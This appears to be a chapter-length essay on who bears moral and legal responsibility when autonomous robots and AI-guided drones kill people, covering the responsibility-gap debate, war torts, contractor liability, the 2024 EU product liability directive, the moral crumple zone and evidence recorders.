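| Commander | Depends on what she knew | Possible, for gross negligence | Usually falls on her employer | Why she sent this robot with this team |
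| Maker | Probably some | Possible, if it faked its tests | Yes, if the robot was defective | How the software got from two words to a shot |
| State | Disputed | Rare | Yes, in most legal systems | Everything above, to the family and the public |
| Robot | None | None | None | None, though it holds evidence |

The leader used "stop him" in its ordinary sense. She would deserve blame if exercises had taught her that the robot might fire on that command and she had agreed to say something else. Otherwise she did little wrong, although she will probably feel terrible. The philosopher Bernard Williams called this feeling agent-regret, using the example of a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It is a decent reaction, but investigators should not treat it as an admission of fault.

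How accountable the commander is depends on what she knew. If test reports showed that the robot misread shouted orders, or if her team had trained with it for only one afternoon, she took an unjustified risk with other people's lives. In many countries, a grossly negligent decision that causes a death can be a crime. If she had checked the reports and trained the team properly, she may only have to explain her decision.

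The maker let a language model turn speech into permission to fire. It could have foreseen that people shout ambiguous things in an emergency, so it could hardly escape blame unless the force had insisted on the feature after a clear warning. The state approved the purchase and employs the officers, so it normally pays for their mistakes. Philosophers disagree about whether an institution can deserve moral blame, but the officials who approved the robot can.

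The robot bears none of the four. Scrapping or retraining it may make the next search safer, but this is repair, not punishment. In 2017 the European Parliament suggested exploring the legal status of "electronic person" for advanced robots. A robot with that status and an insurance fund could pay the family, but the money would still come from whoever paid into the fund.

### The responsibility gap

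A responsibility gap arises when nobody can fairly be held responsible for a harm because a machine's autonomous behaviour caused it. The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the idea in a 2004 article about machines that learn. His argument has four steps.

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for a machine's behaviour only if she can predict that behaviour and has enough control to change it.
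2. A learning machine acts on patterns that nobody wrote and nobody can fully predict.
3. For some of its behaviour, therefore, neither the maker nor the operator has enough knowledge or control.
4. It is unfair to hold anyone responsible for that behaviour.

Matthias mainly had in mind machines that keep learning while people use them. Most AI systems learn from a fixed set of data before deployment, according to Homeland Security News Wire. Matthias's argument is strongest for the minority that keep updating, because the results of a test before the mission may no longer apply to the machine during the mission. But fixed models also behave unexpectedly in situations that their developers never tested.

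Robert Sparrow applied a similar argument to weapons in *Killer Robots*, a 2007 article.

1. A side may fight a war justly only if somebody can bear responsibility for the deaths it causes.
2. The programmers are not responsible for an autonomous weapon's choices if they warned the army that it might attack the wrong targets.
3. The commander is not responsible either, because she does not choose the targets, and the more autonomous the weapon is, the less her orders determine what it does.
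4. The machine is not responsible, because it cannot suffer and so nobody can punish it.
5. There are no other candidates, so using such weapons is wrong.

Sparrow compared autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who have enough autonomy that their commander does not control each of their acts, but not enough to bear full responsibility themselves.

Many critics reject the claim that a commander is responsible only for what she could predict or choose. Someone who fires into a wood does not know whom she will hit, but she can still be held responsible for taking the risk. Harm is also easier to foresee higher up the organisation. If a robot wrongly kills someone in one mission out of 1,000, an officer who sends it out once has little reason to expect a death. A ministry that approves 1,000 missions should expect about one, and the chance of at least one is 63% (1 − 0.999^1000 ≈ 0.63). The ministry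 therefore cannot claim that a death was unforeseeable, even though it could not have known who would die.

Under this reply, somebody is to blame only if the risk was unreasonable. If the robot killed fewer innocent people than officers would have, and the ministry had good evidence of this, the decision to use it may have been right.

Another reply is that responsibility need not rest on one person who controlled the outcome. Marcus Schulzke argued in 2013 that developers and commanders can share it in proportion to what each contributed. Marc Champagne and Ryan Tonkens proposed in 2015 that a sufficiently senior person could accept responsibility in advance, as a kind of blank cheque. Sharing works well when several people each did something slightly wrong, but it helps less when they all acted reasonably, because there is then no fault to divide. Accepting blame in advance is stranger,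 since no decent court would let a mother serve her son's prison sentence, even if she offered. She can promise to pay his debts, though, and a senior officer can similarly take on duties to compensate and explain. Having to sign for a robot also gives the officer a strong reason to find out how it fails.

A third group of critics argues that someone can be accountable for a death even if nobody is to blame. The state can owe the family money, an explanation and a change of policy even if every person involved behaved well. This weakens Sparrow's conclusion, because the state still bears an important kind of responsibility for the death. He could answer that a government might then treat wrongful deaths as a running cost, and that many families want more than money and an explanation.

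No one is to blame for a death in a fairly narrow set of cases, where a well-tested machine fails in a way that nobody could reasonably have foreseen. The same happens with bridges and medicines, and few people conclude that using them is wrong. A more serious worry is that organisations can create such cases. If the maker never tests the robot in dim corridors, the ministry never asks for the results and the commander never sees a manual, each can truthfully claim ignorance, but the people who arranged things this way are to blame for that ignorance. It is also easy to confuse having nobody to blame with lacking evidence of who is to blame, and better records can often supply that evidence.

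### Crimes that need a criminal mind

If the team in the building were soldiers in an armed conflict, the phone case would probably not be a war crime. The statute of the International Criminal Court generally requires the accused to have acted with intent and knowledge. For the crime of attacking civilians, a prosecutor would have to show that somebody meant to direct the attack at civilians, but the leader meant to stop a man she thought might be dangerous.

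The legal position changes if a commander knows that civilian deaths are practically certain. In the earlier base-rate example, only one in five people flagged by the street patrol was an attacker. If a robot fired on everyone it flagged, and its errors were unrelated, the chance that ten shots would all hit attackers would be about one in ten million (0.2^10). A commander who knew this could not plausibly deny knowing that civilians would die. A commander who knows of a real but modest risk falls between these cases. The tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness as enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but the International Criminal Court's general rule is stricter.

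Lawyers sometimes suggest command responsibility as a way round the problem, but the doctrine does not fit robots. It makes a commander guilty if her forces commit crimes, she knew or should have known about them, and she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent them or to have the offenders punished. A prosecutor can prove "should have known" much more easily than intent. However, the doctrine requires a crime by a subordinate, and a robot cannot commit one because it has no intent. It also assumes that the commander can discipline the offender, and she cannot discipline software.

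A legislature could fix this by creating a separate offence of recklessly deploying an autonomous weapon. The offence would concern the commander's own decision to deploy the weapon, so prosecutors would not have to treat the robot as a soldier.

### Making the state pay

A state is responsible under international law for what its armed forces do, whether or not they use autonomous systems. Additional Protocol I requires a party that violates its rules to pay compensation where the case demands it. Neither rule requires proof that an individual committed a crime. But a reasonable mistake may not violate the rules, and compensation usually depends on one government pressing a claim against another. Courts in the victim's country often cannot hear a case against a foreign state because that state has legal immunity.

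In a 2016 article on autonomous weapons, the law professor Rebecca Crootof proposed a way to fill part of this accountability gap. She argued that states should be liable for "war torts", serious violations of the law of armed conflict, even if nobody intended them. A tort is a civil wrong for which someone owes compensation, whether or not it is also a crime. In 2022 she widened the proposal to cover civilian harm from lawful attacks.

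War torts, which would require states to pay for wrongful harm, would give governments a reason to buy better machines. Suppose a robot wrongly kills someone once in 1,000 missions and the state must pay $1 million each time. Halving the error rate would save $500 per mission. If the payment were only $5,000, the saving would be $2.50, and a government might choose to keep paying compensation instead of improving the robot. The scheme would also need a court or claims body that states agreed to obey, and the states with the most advanced weapons have the least reason to agree.

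Governments sometimes pay without accepting guilt. In 1996, eight years after the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the victims' families. It did not admit liability, and no court ever ruled on the shooting.

### Suing the contractor

Victims who cannot sue a government may try to sue the company that supplied it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Hencely v. Fluor* (2026) has made this somewhat easier in the United States. In 2016, a Taliban operative who worked for a subcontractor of the American company Fluor set off a suicide bomb at Bagram Airfield in Afghanistan. The Los Angeles Times' *U.S. troops may sue military contractors for their injuries, Supreme Court rules* (2026) reports that the bomb killed five soldiers and wounded 17. One of the wounded, Winston Hencely, had tried to stop the bomber. According to Mondaq's *U.S. Supreme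 Court Narrows Government-Contractor Defense*, an Army investigation found that Fluor had failed to supervise the operative properly and had given him access to tools he used to build the bomb.

Lower courts dismissed Hencely's suit because Fluor was working alongside the military in a war zone. The Supreme Court revived it in April 2026 by six votes to three. Federal law preserves the government's immunity for combat activities, but the majority held that this does not automatically protect contractors. A contractor can use the defence from *Boyle v. United Technologies*, a 1988 case about a military helicopter, only if the government directed it to do what the victim is suing over. Justice Samuel Alito argued in dissent that such suits interfere with the federal government's exclusive power over war.

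The ruling allows Hencely's case to proceed but does not find Fluor negligent. The Army had approved the bomber's employment despite knowing of his past Taliban links (National Law Review, *Supreme Court Refuses to Extend ‘Battlefield Preemption’ Defense*), so Fluor may still argue that the government accepted much of the risk.

*Boyle* concerned the design of equipment, so it matters more to a robot's maker than to Fluor. It protects a supplier if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier warned of any dangers it knew about and the government did not. If the Pentagon specifies a false-alarm rate of at most 2% and the robot's rate in dim corridors is 6%, the maker has missed the specification and loses the defence. If the robot meets the limit but still shoots an innocent man, the maker is in a much stronger position. The defence is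 harder to apply to a trained model, because the government cannot precisely specify most of what the model will do.

Foreign civilians are probably still the least likely to win in court. In 1992 a federal appeals court dismissed a suit by families of the airliner's passengers against the government and the companies that built the Vincennes's Aegis system. After *Hencely*, companies can rely less on the mere fact that a death happened in combat, but it is uncertain whether such a suit would now succeed.

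### The new European rules

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service from 9 December 2026. The original text read "after 9 December", which literally meant from the 10th. The Official Journal of the European Union's *Corrigendum to Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2026) changed this to "after 8 December", but some guides still repeat the old wording.

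The directive covers harm to people from defective products and treats software as a product. The family of the man with the phone would have to prove that the robot was defective and that the defect caused his death, but not that the maker was careless. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and they can presume a defect if it seems likely and the technology makes proof excessively difficult.

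The family could still lose. The maker might argue that it disclosed the robot's error rate and that no buyer was entitled to expect perfection. It might also show that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, but member states may restrict this defence. Older products also stay under the old rules unless a later substantial modification or update brings them within the new ones (Product Law Perspective, 2026). A robot that police bought in 2025 would therefore usually fall outside the directive, though replacing its language model might bring it in.

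The directive covers manufacturers, importers and other businesses in the supply chain, so it does not make the police force liable for using the robot badly. It also suits police work far better than war, because a family suing over a weapon that soldiers used abroad would face military secrecy and arguments about which country's law applied.

### The person nearest the machine

In the 2010s, the anthropologist Madeleine Elish introduced the term "moral crumple zone" to describe a human operator who takes the blame for a failure they had little control over. In her comparison, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the reputation of the machine and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of Air France Flight 447, after which many people focused more on the operators'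 mistakes than on the automation that had confused them.

In March 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. US accident investigators found that the car had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also disabled the emergency braking that the car's manufacturer had fitted. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided not to charge Uber but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She bore some of the blame, because watching the road was her job and she could have braked. But Uber had assigned one person to watch a car that seldom required her to act, and few people stay alert for long under those conditions.

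Holding an operator to account is fair only if she had all four of the things in this table.

| Condition | What meets it | The leader in the corridor |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Enough of it to notice the problem, decide and act | None, if the robot fired half a second after her shout |
| Information | She knows what the machine is about to do and how often it is wrong | Only if it had announced that it would fire |
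| Training | She has practised this kind of failure | Only if exercises had included misread orders |
| Power | A halt that works, and no punishment for using it in good faith | Yes, if she carried a halt button, but it was useless without time |

Extra training cannot make up for having only half a second to intervene, and even a perfect halt button is useless to an operator who doesn't know she needs it. Automation bias makes the test for holding her accountable stricter, since she may have had the correct information on her screen while everything in her training encouraged her to accept the machine's label. But an operator who skipped the training, or switched off the warnings because they annoyed her, cannot use the resulting ignorance as an excuse.

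The opposite danger is that people use the machine to escape blame. A leader who wanted the man dead could shout something ambiguous and later blame the software. An investigation that assumes operators are always victims would miss this.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

On 6 July 2026, a small Russian drone hit a wall near a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and exploded. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, Oleksii Svirin, 41, and Roman Karpii, 48. Outlook India cited early reports of two dead and nine injured. In August, the New York Times investigation *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026) reported that no human pilot had guided the drone and that it had chosen its exact target itself.

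The drone was a Molniya, a cheap fixed-wing model. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) explains why Ukrainian investigators believe these drones were autonomous. They carried cameras but no antennas for contact with an operator, and the one that killed the three people was flying in a group of about six that transmitted no radio signals. Investigators also found Nvidia Jetson Orin modules, small computers that cost a few hundred dollars and are used in robots. Ukrainian officials said the unencrypted data on them included terrain images for navigation and code showing which kinds of object the drones were trained to attack.

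The investigators infer from this that people programmed the drone to fly to a particular gas station, and that near the end of the flight its software searched for an object it could recognise, most likely propane tanks. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* reports that, before reaching its target, the drone failed to clear an apartment building and exploded near people sheltering below.

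The evidence for autonomy is considerably better than for the test near Chasiv Yar because investigators had hardware and code to examine, though some of it is still uncertain. Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* ("Russia tests a new AI weapon") notes that a drone can follow a preset route without choosing anything, so the missing antennas prove little by themselves. The code is stronger evidence, but it shows only what the software could do, not what it did in the drone's last seconds.

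Accounts also differ over which drones the computer modules came from. Tom's Hardware reports that investigators recovered modules from this attack as well as from intact drones. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) places them in the wreckage of other drones. The Times's reporters photographed modules in two drones that had not exploded, and Meduza notes that the wreckage of the fatal drone does not appear in the Times article. The claim that the fatal drone carried the same equipment therefore rests on Ukrainian officials, whose country is at war with Russia. Gizmodo's *Fully AI-Guided Russian Drones Have Reportedly Killed Ukrainian Civilians* reports that Russia has not publicly acknowledged the incident.

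Many headlines called the strike a first. Kateryna Bondar, a researcher at the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, told Kramer more cautiously that it "would be the first documented case" of a Russian drone with such a system killing civilians. The claim does not cover autonomous weapons in general, because Ukraine had already tested one on Russian soldiers.

The people who might have to answer for the deaths depend on which account is true.

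| What happened | Who has most to answer for |
|---|---|
| People chose this gas station, and the software picked the tanks | Those who chose the station |
| People chose only an area, and the software found something on its list | Those who released the drone there, and those who put propane tanks on the list |
| The drone flew a preset route and chose nothing | Those who planned the route, as with an ordinary missile |
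| The software was meant to avoid the building and failed | Also the developers, and whoever approved a test over a city |

None of these accounts leaves a large responsibility gap. A gas station is normally a civilian object, and deliberately attacking one is a war crime whether a pilot or a computer selects the target. Local air defence officials told Kramer that Russia had been aiming its autonomous drones at civilian objects such as pumps and tanks, and at military recruitment centres, though nobody knows why it chose these targets. If the station supplied fuel to forces fighting Russia, it might have been a lawful target, and a court would instead have to consider whether the attackers took precautions and whether the harm to civilians was excessive. In every account, the three people died because the drone crashed, and nobody has suggested that its software selected them.

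Nvidia is less accountable because it sells a general-purpose computer to students and start-ups and is far removed from the decision to attack a city. It told reporters that it does not sell the modules in Russia, that resellers offer them widely, and that it cannot track them after a sale. Its duty to explain would grow if investigators traced many modules to the same few resellers and Nvidia kept supplying them.

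The main obstacle is that the people most responsible are presumably in Russia, which will not hand them over. In 2024 the International Criminal Court issued warrants for senior Russian commanders over attacks on Ukraine's power grid, which shows it can accuse people of attacking civilian objects, but it has not been able to arrest the commanders.

### Building the evidence in

Engineers can make it much harder to claim that nobody knows what happened, though they cannot make anyone confess or pay. In 2017 Alan Winfield and Marina Jirotka proposed that robots carry an "ethical black box", modelled on an aircraft's flight recorder. For the robot in the corridor, the recorder should keep the camera images, the sound, every label with its score, the software version, the orders as the robot interpreted them, and the time of each step. Storage is rarely the problem, since an hour of ordinary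 compressed video takes only about two gigabytes.

A recorder can show that the software labelled a phone as a gun, but not why. To find out, engineers may have to rerun the model on the saved images and see what changes the label. If the machine keeps learning, they need a saved copy of each version to reproduce the decision. An attack drone usually destroys its own recorder, so the unit that launches it should keep a copy of its target list, map and software.

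The owner also controls the recorder. Ukraine's investigators learned so much in Zaporizhzhia because someone had left the data unencrypted, but a careful army would encrypt it to keep it from the enemy. One compromise is to send an independent body a short digital fingerprint of each file after the mission. The body could later tell whether anyone had altered the file, without having seen its contents. It could not tell whether the robot had failed to record something, and a robot without a link cannot send the fingerprint until it returns.

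Logs of authorisations and refusals, such as the record of overrides kept by Arkin's responsibility advisor, can protect a soldier who refused to approve a bad shot and expose a commander who overrode ten warnings in a week. But they can also worsen the moral crumple zone, in which an operator with little control takes the blame. An entry such as "operator approved, 14:02:07" looks like a considered decision even if the operator had two seconds and a misleading screen. The log should therefore include what the screen showed and how long the operator had to decide. A force that finds logged refusals embarrassing may also choose to buy robots that never refuse.

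Naming a responsible person for each mission helps to meet the tracing condition, because that person has to understand the machine before it leaves. Before signing, they should see its error rates for the type of environment where it will operate, know what it will do if the communications link fails, and be free to refuse. However, the organisation may give the job to a junior officer who cannot realistically say no. The mission signature also cannot cover decisions that other people made years earlier, so named people should be responsible for the purchase and the test results too.

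These records are of limited use if only the people under suspicion can read them. Aviation is a useful model because its accident investigators work separately from prosecutors and aim to prevent the next crash. People often speak more freely when the interviewer is not trying to convict them. But a victim's family may want a conviction, so a separate criminal inquiry has to remain possible, and witnesses who know this may say less. Help Net Security's *The world must establish red lines for autonomous AI weapons* calls for international rules on incident reporting, forensic work and authority to investigate after a strike.

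Outside investigations are easiest to start with domestic police shootings, because many countries already have an independent body that investigates them and could require access to a robot's records. War is much harder because one side usually holds the wreckage, the other holds the orders, and neither wants to share. Mother Jones (2026) lists the United States, Israel and Russia among the arms producers that opposed quick, binding rules at the November talks in Geneva. Until such states accept outside investigators, most evidence about a strike will come from whoever reaches the wreckage first.
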